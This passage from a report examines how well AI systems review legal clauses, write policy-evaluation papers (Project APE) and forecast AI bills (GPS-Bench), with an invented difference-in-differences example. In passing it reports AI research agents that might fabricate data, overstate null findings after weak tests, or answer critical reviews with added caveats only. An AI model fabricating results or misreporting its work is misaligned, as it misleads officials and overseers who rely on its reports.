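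Congress can expressly pre-empt, or displace, state law, but courts also infer pre-emption when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. The clause doesn't address pre-emption. A company can obey both deadlines, so a court would probably let California's rule stand, though a developer could still argue that state reporting obstructs a single national system. Adding a sentence to the bill on whether state reporting rules survive would prevent most of that dispute.

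The White House's National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026 calls on Congress to pass AI legislation that would pre-empt state rules, according to the National Law Review. The framework is a proposal and doesn't displace any state law itself, so an AI system that cited it as existing law would be wrong, even though the document is real.

After review, the main sentence might read as follows.

> A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Agency within 72 hours after any of its employees, contractors or monitoring systems first identifies facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the incident has occurred, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

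This version is longer and less ambiguous, but lawyers could still argue about "reasonable grounds". It also counts both deadlines from the same moment, even if the company learns only later that lives are at risk, and another reviewer would probably object to that.

### How well AI does legal work

If the lawyer's time is the main expense, an office will want to know whether AI can also do some of the review. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on legal research. Legal experts wrote 413 open-ended questions about US law, each with a reference answer, supporting authorities and a pass-or-fail marking scheme. Thirteen leading AI models answered the questions with access to web search and case-law search. The researchers compared an AI judge's marks with those of attorneys, then used the judge to mark the answers.

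The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions. Models that searched more or cost more to run were not more accurate. A single missing authority can fail an otherwise good answer, but a lawyer reviewing a clause needs marking that strict. If the reporting clause raised three such questions and the model's results on them were independent, it would get all three fully right 8% of the time. Stronger models are now available and would probably score higher. An office would need to know how often its own lawyers get such questions fully right.

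Models did much better in the tests on Thai and Colombian law, but those tests showed only that they can cite real laws and recognise a right answer in a list. *Legal Research Bench* tested whether they could find everything relevant, which is the hard part of checking a clause against existing law.

The kind of error has also changed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about federal court cases. Those rates are now out of date, although prominent law firms were still filing documents that contained hallucinations in April 2026.

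Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, tested question answering on AI legislation, using 947 laws, standards and other policy documents and 300 questions drawn from expert commentary. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 for accuracy without web search. Mistral 7B, the small model they built on, scored 0.581 alone and between 0.559 and 0.605 with a system that looked up relevant passages. The lowest score, 0.559, came from the version in which they had specially trained both the search system and the model.

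Two of the errors they found would matter for the reporting clause. When the relevant law was missing from the collection, the system often retrieved an older, related one and gave a confident wrong answer. It also confused jurisdictions, because AI laws share vocabulary. The European Union's AI Act, for example, also sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but for high-risk AI systems rather than frontier models. A system could easily combine California's deadline with the European conditions. A lawyer can catch this by opening both laws, but only if she thinks to check which one the passage came from.

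There is less evidence on drafting. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared the reasons models gave for Romanian bills with the official reasons submitted to the country's Senate. The leading models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning. They did well on bills that followed a familiar template, but gave plausible, unfounded reasons for politically unusual ones. This suggests models can write a convincing preamble for a routine rule. But a high score doesn't show that the reasons are true or that they are the agency's real ones, and an agency needs both in court.

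*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports an older test that was closer to legal drafting, in which models wrote a judgment for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners praised the style and language, but no model produced a consistent judgment based on the right provisions. Some cited provisions that didn't exist, and others applied real ones to irrelevant points. The models are now more than a year old, so the failure rate is out of date, but the result is still a warning that well-written legal text can be legally wrong.

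None of these studies measured how often an AI-drafted clause fails each layer of review, which is what an agency most needs to know. To measure this, DOT could take 50 rules that its lawyers have already finished and give Gemini only the instructions that the original drafters had. Lawyers would then review the AI's clauses and the first human drafts without knowing which was which, and record the errors found at each layer and the hours spent on each clause. To keep Gemini from drawing on the finished rules, the department would have to choose rules published after the model's training data ends and switch off web search.

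AI looks useful for finding loopholes in draft regulations. An office can ask several models to find a reading of a reporting clause under which a company would not have to report. Many of the suggestions will be silly, but a lawyer can dismiss a silly one in a minute, and a good one may prevent years of litigation. The models don't have to be reliable, because a lawyer checks their suggestions before anyone acts on them. If they find no loophole, though, that is little evidence that none exists.

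### What only a court can settle

Legal review ends with predicting how a court would read the regulation's text. The dispute between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence shows how uncertain such predictions can be. ROSS, a start-up, copied summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. Much of the case concerned fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

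In September 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, decided that a jury would have to settle the question. In February 2025, applying the same statute to a case he knew well, he changed his mind and ruled that the copying was not fair use. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026, according to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The answer had taken more than six years, and ROSS had closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

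The court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, which produces new text or images, so its ruling didn't settle in general whether fair use covers training chatbots on copyrighted work. A lawyer who predicted in 2020 that ROSS would lose can now claim to have been right, but it's too early to judge a prediction that courts would reject fair use for AI training in general.

Fair use is an unusually hard case because Congress deliberately left it open-ended. A reporting deadline leaves less to argue about, and most clauses never reach a court. But a clause may have gone unchallenged only because no company has yet had enough money at stake to fight over it. The first large fine could change that for the 72-hour rule.

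An agency can reduce the uncertainty without waiting for a lawsuit by publishing a dozen worked examples with the rule, such as the stolen weights and the Friday alert, and stating when the report would be due in each. Writing them might take a lawyer two days. A court could still disagree with the agency, but companies would know how the agency intends to enforce the rule. If the drafters can't agree on an example, they will know which words to fix before the rule takes effect.

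## Project APE: checking AI-written studies of policies already in force

Once a law has been in force for a few years, analysts can use data to estimate what it did. Most policies never get a rigorous study of this kind, and the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich is testing whether AI agents could do the missing studies. Its Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project had generated 1,000 economics papers by 13 April 2026, according to Zampa's *Following the Crowd* (2026).

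Each paper begins with some human input, such as a policy area. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then chooses a question, downloads public data, writes and runs the statistical code, and drafts the paper. If the data are unavailable, it is supposed to switch to another question instead of inventing numbers. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes 11 other models from seven providers that rank ideas, review drafts and audit code. The pipeline also scans the code for fabricated data and reruns it to see whether the results match.

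The finished papers enter a tournament against recent articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, compares two papers at a time and picks the better one. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a chess-style rating system turns the results into scores. A paper that fails the integrity checks is given extra losses.

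So far the human papers are well ahead. In April their average rating was 1743, against 1263 for the AI papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reported that the human papers won 82.9% of their matches. In February the AI papers were winning only 3.5% of matches against human ones, according to *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). The lab replaced the judge between these two results, so the win rates are not directly comparable as a measure of improvement. The lab warns that the AI papers "should not be used for evidence-based policy making", as quoted in *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems.

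### Difference-in-differences

Most APE papers use difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in a place that adopted a policy with how it changed in a place that didn't.

Suppose State A passes a law requiring a caseworker to approve every benefit cut that software proposes. State B uses similar software but has no such law. Auditors in both states count wrongful cuts per 10,000 claimants. All the figures are invented.

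| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State A (new law) | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| State B (no law) | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| **Difference between the changes** | | | **−7** |

Wrongful cuts also fell in State B, so the law does not account for the whole fall of 12 in State A. The method uses State B's fall of 5 to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened in State A without the law. On that estimate, State A would have gone from 50 to 45 wrongful cuts per 10,000 claimants. It went to 38, so the law prevented 7.

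This works only if outcomes in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law, an assumption economists call parallel trends. The estimated effect depends heavily on this assumption, but nobody can observe whether it holds, because State A did pass the law.

| What would have happened in State A without the law | Wrongful cuts without the law | Actual | Effect of the law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
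| A fall of 5, as in State B | 45 | 38 | −7 |
| A fall of 12.5%, as in State B | 43.75 | 38 | −5.75 |
| A fall of 12, because State A also replaced its software that year | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| A fall of 15, because the new software was even better | 35 | 38 | +3 |

In the last row, the caseworkers made things worse, perhaps by overruling the software when it was right. The data are the same in all four rows. If the paper reports −7, anyone who reruns its code will get −7, even if the law did nothing.

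### Reproducing a result and checking whether it is valid

Rerunning a study's code checks whether its results reproduce. If the data and code are in order, this takes an hour or less, and software can do it unattended. It catches mistyped numbers, results that no longer match the data, and missing files. Asterisk's *Can We Trust Social Science Yet?* cites a 2024 study in which 85% of papers from top economics and political science journals passed this check with minor changes to the code. The article calls this the lowest possible bar, since a bug that duplicates some of the data would not stop a program from running.

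Finding a bug like that requires reading the code, and recent models are good at it. *Can AI do replications?* describes an economics paper whose code calculated changes over time without first sorting the data by city, so some of the "changes" were differences between cities. GPT-5.2 found the mistake in 17 minutes and GPT-5.4 in four. Both also questioned an assumption that the paper's causal claim depended on. This is only one paper, and the planted-error studies show that models also miss many errors, but an office should ask for this kind of review before paying a person to do it.

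Checking validity means finding out whether −7 is the effect of the law. An economist would first compare the two states in earlier years. If wrongful cuts had been falling by two a year in both states for a decade, parallel trends would be more believable. She would then look for anything else that changed in State A around the same time, including the software. She would ask why State A passed the law when it did, because legislatures often act after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better anyway. She would also make sure that State B had not quietly told its own caseworkers to check more cuts.

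She could also run placebo tests, which apply the method where the true effect should be zero. For example, she could pretend that the law took effect three years earlier. If the method still showed a large fall, something other than the law was probably responsible. But a paper can pass every such test and still be wrong, because none of them would detect a software upgrade that happened in the same month as the law.

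If this work takes a week and costs 4,000 dollars per paper, checking APE's first 1,000 papers would take one economist about 20 years and cost four million dollars. Writing them is far cheaper. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports an average of 0.80 to 1.50 dollars in model fees for a similar system in which a person chooses the research question and approves the final paper. Having the system inspect the dataset before proposing questions raised the share of feasible questions from 41% to 87%. That check is worth having because it is automatic, but a feasible question can still lack a good comparison group.

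The distinction between reproduction and validity also applies to studies that don't use difference-in-differences. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026), language models read the acknowledgments of 11,718 economics working papers. Claude carried out the study under Wallsten's direction, and ChatGPT replicated it independently. The share of papers thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% after. A second model can check whether the first counted these acknowledgments correctly, but not whether economists hired fewer assistants. Wallsten points out that they may have thanked fewer of them instead.

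### An experiment with 288 researchers

The largest experiment on using AI to reproduce research is already dated. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human help. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code, and propose up to two further tests of the findings.

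| Teams | Reproduced the results |
|---|---:|
| Human-only | 94% |
| AI-assisted | 91% |
| AI-led | 37% |

The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams. So AI assistance had no measurable benefit in this experiment and may have made people less careful.

The events took place between February and November 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues call 37% a lower bound on what AI can do. Newer agents do much better. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original margins of error more than 70% of the time. The task differs from the 2024 one, so comparing the figures gives only a rough measure of progress, but 37% is now too low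 to plan around.

The cost of the human check is less likely to change. Checking one paper took three people seven hours, which is 21 hours of skilled labour, or about 1,000 dollars at 50 dollars an hour. That time covered the reproduction, the search for coding errors and the further tests, but not an investigation of what else was happening when the policy took effect.

### A method that looks mechanical

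In March 2026 the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham examined the 592 papers then on the APE site. He reported in *AI One-Shot Papers* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) that 64.2% described their method as difference-in-differences or an event study, which traces the same kind of comparison year by year around the date of a policy. Nearly 74% mentioned difference-in-differences at least three times, compared with about 35% of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers in the corresponding branch of economics.

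He argues that agents tend to choose the method because it looks mechanical, though doing it well takes a lot of judgment. An agent can find a policy with a start date, download the outcomes, label some states as treated and run a standard regression without ever checking whether State B is a fair comparison.

The routine can also fail in a way that is hard to see when states adopt the same law at different times. Suppose State B adopts it two years after State A. A standard regression may then use State A as a comparison for State B, although State A's law may still be reducing wrongful cuts there. State B's improvement will look small next to State A's, and the law will look less effective than it is. Economists have developed methods that avoid this, and an agent can use them if it recognises the problem.

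Choosing the method so often isn't itself a mistake. Human economists use it more and more, and Li points out that APE searches for policy changes that create natural comparisons, which favours it. But Li's results fit a narrower version of the criticism. He used AI models to score 912 APE papers and 41 published ones, and found no significant difference in how thoroughly they tested the robustness of their results. The largest gap in execution was in explaining why an effect occurred. An agent can run extra regressions by routine, but explaining why wrongful cuts fell requires some knowledge of caseworkers' daily work.

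The method will be especially hard to use on AI laws. California's SB 53 applies to a handful of large developers, and a company that changes its safety procedures to comply will probably change them everywhere. If so, there is no unaffected state to compare with California. An agent could still download data for Texas and run the regression, but the result would not be a valid estimate of the law's effect.

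AI laws are also new, so there is little research on them for agents to imitate. Zampa measured how crowded the literature is around each APE paper by comparing its abstract with the 100 most similar ones among 1.67 million economics abstracts. AI papers in crowded areas did better in the tournament, but human papers did not. One explanation is that agents work better where they have many examples to follow. Another is that the judge favours familiar topics, though it would then presumably favour familiar human papers too. Because there are only 41 human papers, Zampa treats the first explanation as suggestive. If it is right, a good record on minimum wages or school funding is weak evidence of how well agents would evaluate an AI law.

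### When 150 agents answer the same question

Agents given the same data and the same question can reach opposite answers. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks large American companies and asked them six questions, including whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found it had grown by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found it had fallen by nearly 5% a year.

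Both answers can be right, because the value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls. Rerunning the code would confirm both. A reader who saw only one paper would not know that the result depended on a choice the agent made without being asked.

The agents agreed much more closely when the question defined the measure precisely. All 150 found that the quoted bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had narrowed. Half of their estimates fell within a range of 0.43 percentage points a year, compared with 10.69 points for volume. A partial definition helped less. For another kind of spread, agents had to compare the trade price with the market price "some time after the trade", with no length of time specified, and the range was 5.28 points.

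Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of bringing the agents' estimates closer together. Written criticism from AI reviewers hardly narrowed the range. Showing each agent the five highest-rated reports cut the range by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same type of measure. Of 87 agents that had been using one measure of market efficiency, 62 switched to the one in the top reports. But the overall range of estimates for market efficiency widened because not all of the agents switched.

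Gao and Xiao describe the convergence as imitation, because the agents adopted the measures in the top reports whether or not they had a good reason to. AI reviewers had chosen those reports. If 140 of 150 agents estimate the effect of State A's law as −7, they may all have copied the same well-regarded paper.

The study concerns trends in a financial market, so the agents didn't have to estimate a counterfactual. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI systems and human economists did estimate causal effects. Their median estimates were similar, and the human estimates had more extreme outliers. The similar medians are encouraging about the typical AI estimate, but the AI systems and the economists could have made the same mistaken assumption.

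Running several agents is cheap enough to be routine. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the median cost of a first analysis was $3.17, so 20 would cost about $63. The spread of answers shows which choices affect the result, but the true answer can easily fall outside it. For example, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, so the spread doesn't show what a different approach would have found.

The better remedy is to specify the quantity before the agent sees the data, as *Claude Code 53* recommends. For State A, the instructions would specify which claimants to count, over what period, and whether to compare changes in numbers or in percentages. That last choice alone changes the estimate from −7 to −5.75. According to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*, APE similarly has its agents record a timestamped research plan before the analysis. But if an agent writes the plan, an official still has to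 read it and decide whether it addresses the right question.

### What a language-model judge can certify

APE's judge is instructed to reward new questions, credible methods and honesty about limitations, even when a paper finds no effect, and to penalise weak methods, failed placebo tests and shallow analysis. A model can do a fair amount of this from the text. It can check whether a paper shows trends from before the policy, whether the conclusion matches the tables, and whether the paper tests any alternatives.

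Like other reviewers, the judge will usually miss omissions. If the paper doesn't mention that State A replaced its software in the month the law took effect, a small model is unlikely to have that information. A judge with web access might find it, but some relevant facts are unrecorded and known only to people at the welfare department.

The tournament measures which paper the judge prefers, and the judge may prefer a paper that is better written or more ambitious even if its estimate is wrong. Li attributes about 71% of the gap between AI and human papers to the quality of their ideas. But the models that scored the ideas were trained on past publication decisions, and journals reward originality. An official deciding whether to keep State A's law would get more help from a dull study with a sound comparison group than from an original study without one.

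AI judges also disagree with each other. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers scored the same five AI-written papers on how easily a reader could verify them. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average of 4.3 out of 5, and Muse Wonder gave 2.8. A reviewer inside the system that wrote the papers had given earlier drafts a 5.0, but it could see the full records. In Grundl's study, AI reviewers consistently ranked AI submissions above human ones, the reverse of APE's result. Everyone in that study worked on the same question, so the agents' weakness in choosing questions could not count against them. The reviewers may also simply like the way AI systems write. APE uses a judge from a different company than the agent's to reduce that risk.

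The number of papers creates another problem that no judge can see by reading them one or two at a time. If none of 1,000 policies had any effect, about 50 papers would still report an effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and each could be flawlessly written. An official who searches the collection for policies that work would find those 50 first. She needs to know how many policies the agents studied, including the ones that seemed to do nothing. APE helps by publishing its failures along with its papers.

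### Grading by people who know the question

An alternative is to have agents attempt questions that experts have just spent months on, and have those experts grade the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this a shadow evaluation. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Because the papers weren't public, the agents could not look up the findings, which removes the most obvious source of leakage.

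The original authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computing, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the most promising ones after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem, failed, and concluded that no such method existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A policy agent could easily make the same mistake by studying too few claimants to detect a fall of 7 in 10,000, finding nothing significant, and reporting that the law had no effect.

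AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults during the work, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. The reviewers also listed the fatal problems among many trivial ones, so the agents treated all of them as equally important. Kirgis and colleagues add that because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

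Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but stronger models have come out since. Both papers were about AI research rather than policy, but the design would suit policy well. A team that had just finished studying State A's law would know about the software upgrade and could see at once whether an agent had found it. Grading takes experts days, so an office could run a few such tests of a system but not one for every paper.

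The original study can also be wrong about a policy's effect, because no one observes what would have happened without the policy. Two kinds of test avoid this problem. One uses real data with invented laws. A researcher picks states and dates at random, tells the agents that a law took effect there, and counts how often they report a significant effect. With 200 invented laws, about ten such reports would be normal and 40 would be alarming. At Gao and Xiao's median cost, the analyses would cost about $630. But real legislatures don't act at random, so this tests how agents handle the statistics, not whether they choose fair comparisons.

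The other test does cover comparisons. Governments occasionally assign places in a programme by lottery, and comparing winners with losers gives a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect. Before that estimate is published, agents could try to estimate the same effect using data on people who never entered the lottery. Such programmes are rare and seldom resemble an AI law, but a few dozen would show how far off the agents' estimates tend to be.

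## GPS-Bench: forecasting which AI laws pass and whom they affect

Project APE's agents study policies already in force, but legislators and officials often need a forecast while a bill is still a proposal. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares such forecasts with the public record. GPS stands for Governance Policy Simulator, the researchers' system for predicting what will happen to an AI policy and to the people and organisations it affects.

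GPS-Bench appeared in September 2026 and covers 1,233 AI governance instruments, including bills, laws, regulations and standards. People annotated 679 test cases, using cited evidence to record whom each policy affected and how. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled another 4,235 records, mainly for training. Individual tests use only part of this material. For example, the main results on who gains and who loses come from 153 bills dated 2024 or later.

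The benchmark scores three questions:

1. Does the measure pass?
2. Which of 34 kinds of actor, such as regulators, start-ups or insurers, does it affect?
3. Does it help or harm each of them?

### Balanced accuracy and F1

Ordinary accuracy is a poor score for the first question because most bills fail, so always predicting failure would do well. Balanced accuracy is the average of a forecaster's accuracy on bills that passed and her accuracy on bills that failed. Always predicting failure scores 0.5, because it gets every passed bill wrong and every failed bill right. If 10 of 100 bills pass, a forecaster who correctly predicts 8 of the 10 passes and 72 of the 90 failures scores 0.8.

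The second question uses F1, the same score as in the *DiscoveryAgent* audit. Suppose a bill affects five of the 34 kinds of actor, and a model names ten, including four of the five. Its precision is 40%, because four of its ten answers are right, and its recall is 80%, because it found four of the five. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.53 here. A model that named all 34 would find every affected actor but score only 0.26.

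For the third question, Le and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "helped" and "harmed". Always choosing the more common answer scores 0.39.

### Predicting passage

A baseline is a simple prediction rule that a model must beat for its score to be meaningful. The baseline for passage uses only a bill's jurisdiction to predict whether it will pass.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
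|---|---:|
| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| The bill | 0.80 |
| The bill and preceding events | 0.89 |
| The bill and a discussion among simulated actors | 0.96 (contaminated) |

So a model that read about the bill did worse than a rule that ignored it. The rule did well partly because of how the researchers assembled the collection. The August version contained 984 instruments, according to their dataset page, *GPS-Bench: AI Bills and Expert Analyses* (2026). Of the 240 that were no longer live, 220 were US federal bills that died when their Congress adjourned. For the states, the researchers had gathered most of the AI laws enacted but only a small share of the bills introduced. Predicting that bills in Congress would fail and almost everything else would pass would therefore work well.

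That rule can't help an official who wants to know which of ten bills before the same legislature will pass. The closest test of this used 329 US bills and gave the models little more than each bill's title. Three models scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than chance. Le and colleagues used titles because their own summaries reveal the outcome of most US bills, even with words such as "enacted" and "vetoed" removed. These hints may explain some of the gap between these scores and 0.80, but not all of it, because a title also contains less information than a summary.

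Adding preceding events raised the score to 0.89, only slightly above the jurisdiction rule. The table of passage results omits the number of bills and the margin of error, so the difference could be chance. The events may help by showing political timing, such as a scandal just before a bill's introduction. They may also reveal the outcome, because bills that die quietly attract little commentary. When Le and colleagues required evidence of preceding events in a separate, leak-free test, they had to exclude the only recent failure in their register because nobody had published an analysis of it.

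The score of 0.96 comes from a setup in which simulated actors discussed the bill before the system made a forecast. Le and colleagues say this result is contaminated by leakage and report it only as an upper bound. A vendor who quotes the score without that caveat could mislead a buyer.

### Why the main model is so old

The main predictions came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI announced on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The model was more than three years old when the benchmark appeared. Le and colleagues chose it because its training data ended, by their account, in September 2021, well before the test bills.

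They still found signs that the model knew about later events. Asked about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it got four right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six. Paleka and colleagues warn that a developer's stated cutoff is only a guideline, since some later data can get into training, and they treat the release date as the strict limit. By that standard, GPT-3.5 could have learned about events in early 2023 but could not have memorised a vote in 2024, so any leak about a 2024 vote would have to come from the prompt, for instance one of the revealing summaries.

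Newer models would probably make better forecasts, but their training data may include the outcomes. Instructing them to ignore what happened after a certain date doesn't solve this because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff.

Even a faint memory of a bill's outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026) work this out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* for forecasts scored by squared error, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose a bill passed, and a model with no knowledge of the result would have given it a 40% chance. The squared error would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If traces of the outcome in the model's training data pull the forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 70% and the error falls by three quarters,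 to 0.09. If forecasts were scored only as right or wrong, the same leak would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

A common test for leakage compares a model's scores on older and newer questions. Zhang and Stadie ran this test on five leading models, using only questions resolved after the models' training ended. Four scored suspiciously higher on the older questions, though their training data could not have contained the answers. The older questions were closer to the training cutoffs, so the models had more relevant information about them. Zhang and Stadie propose difference-in-differences, the method most APE papers use. An evaluator compares the change in the suspect model's scores with the change for a similar model whose training data can't include the outcomes. But if the second model is too weak to benefit from recent information, the comparison will overstate the leakage.

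Using an old model avoids some of these problems but provides little evidence of what current models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares recent AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. As Epoch AI notes, ForecastBench avoids contamination by asking about events that haven't happened yet. But some of its questions come from prediction markets, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can copy the market's odds. Models can't do this for most state bills, which have no prediction market.

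### Three usable failures

The researchers could instead test a current model on bills introduced after its training ended. But a legislature can pass a bill at any time, while a bill usually counts as failed only when the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. As a result, nearly all recent bills with known outcomes are ones that passed. The researchers' register contained 87 bills introduced after January 2025, when one model's knowledge ended, but only 19 had both a known outcome and the required evidence. Of those, 18 had passed and one had failed.

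Adding international measures brought the number of usable failures to three: one vetoed state bill and two withdrawn measures from outside the United States. With so few, each additional failure a model predicts correctly raises its balanced accuracy by 0.17. A model that got all three right could still be wrong about most failures, because three correct predictions are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%.

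A model might also guess the answer from the fact that the question was asked, which Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. If an evaluator asks mid-session about a bill whose outcome is already known, the bill probably passed, because most failures aren't official yet. The researchers recommend using a question only once the evaluator could have confirmed any possible answer to it. For a bill in Congress, this usually means waiting until Congress adjourns.

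Le and colleagues kept 68 dated predictions about pending bills to score after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027. Looking up the outcomes should take one person less than a day.

The test may then have the opposite problem of too few successes. Of the 558 AI-related bills they found in federal records covering six Congresses, only 14 had become law. At that rate, we would expect one or two of 68 bills to pass, and there is roughly an 18% chance that none would. Balanced accuracy can't be calculated without at least one success. Bills that researchers choose to track may pass more often than average, but always predicting failure would still probably be right for more than 60 of the 68.

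Probabilities would be more informative than yes-or-no answers. A model that gave the bills that passed a 20% chance and most of the others 1% would be useful to an official, even though it never predicted passage. The researchers could compare its squared errors with those of a rule that gives every bill the historical rate of 2.5%. They should also decide before January how to count a bill that dies after Congress has copied its text into a larger act.

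### Predicting who gains and who loses

Le and colleagues compared two main ways of predicting a measure's effects. In a joint prediction, the model considers all the affected actors together. In the other, it plays each actor separately and says whether the measure would help or harm that actor. The team also fine-tuned (further trained) a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on labelled examples. The scores below are comparable only within each test set.

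| Test set | Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| 153 bills, human labels | Always the more common answer | 0.39 |
| | GPT-3.5, separate simulated actors | 0.65 |
| | GPT-3.5, one joint prediction | 0.77 |
| Separate human-labelled set | Small model, no fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| | Fine-tuned on AI labels | 0.63 |
| | Fine-tuned on human labels | 0.67 |
| | Fine-tuned on both | 0.72 |
| 1,331 pairs of bills and actors, human and AI labels | DeepSeek-V3, no fine-tuning | 0.56 |
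| | Small model, fine-tuned on both | 0.85 |

The joint prediction scored higher than the separate actors' predictions, including when Le and colleagues used two newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. One likely reason is that the effects on different actors are connected. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers, and a model playing only a consumer has less reason to think about the platforms. Letting the actors see each other's answers and revise once didn't help. Three rounds of messages raised their score to 0.70, still below the joint prediction's score. Of the messages the researchers analysed, 77% went to actors who already agreed with the sender.

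The simulated actors also said too often that a bill affected them. On the second question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 when it predicted for all 34 actors jointly but 0.25 when it simulated each one separately, about what it would have scored by naming all 34 every time. An office that wants a quick forecast should therefore ask one model about all the actors at once, which also takes far fewer calls.

But the 0.77 makes the task look easier than it is, because the researchers told the model which actors the bill affected and asked only whether each gained or lost. An official would have to identify those actors first, and the model was much worse at that.

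The largest fine-tuning run took about 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning raised the small model's score on human labels from 0.60 to 0.72. The 0.85 is harder to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied some of the labels for both training and testing, so the small model may have learned how Claude labels policies as well as how policies affect people. Le and colleagues call fine-tuning the strongest method, but these results don't include a comparison with GPT-3.5's joint prediction on the same cases.

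### Judgments about effects

Deciding whether a law helped a company takes more judgment than checking whether it passed. For example, Intel received grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 US law that subsidises chip factories, and the government later converted the grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. Le and colleagues list Intel as a beneficiary but code the impact as negative, because Intel lost independence in exchange for the money. Another annotator could reasonably decide that Intel was better off with the money, even with the government as a shareholder.

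Neither annotator can observe what would have happened if Congress had never passed the act. The impact score therefore measures how well a forecast matches an annotator's opinion about an event, rather than the event itself, as the passage score does. A model could score badly on impact because it disagreed with the annotator about Intel, even if it had correctly predicted the grants and the stake.

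The labels can also rest on predictions. Le and colleagues drew their records of impacts partly from expert analyses by law firms, think tanks and news organisations. In the August dataset, 165 of the 398 analyses came from law firms, which typically explain to clients what a new law will require. If an annotator codes "harmed" because a lawyer expected high compliance costs, a model that also answers "harmed" has matched the lawyer's expectation, which nobody has checked against the actual costs. The dataset page describes the analyses as "expert commentary, not adjudicated truth" and notes that experts often disagree.

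The score also doesn't measure how large an effect is. A rule that requires an afternoon of paperwork from a company and one that bankrupts it both count as harm, though an official would care a great deal about the difference.

Checking these judgments takes much longer than checking whether a bill passed. If each bill affects five kinds of actor and an annotator spends half an hour on the evidence for each, 68 bills would take 170 hours, or 8,500 dollars at 50 dollars an hour. Having a second person independently label 50 of the impacts would show how far a score can be trusted. If the two people agreed on only 80%, the difference between a model that scored 0.77 and one that scored 0.80 would mean little.

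### Believable simulations

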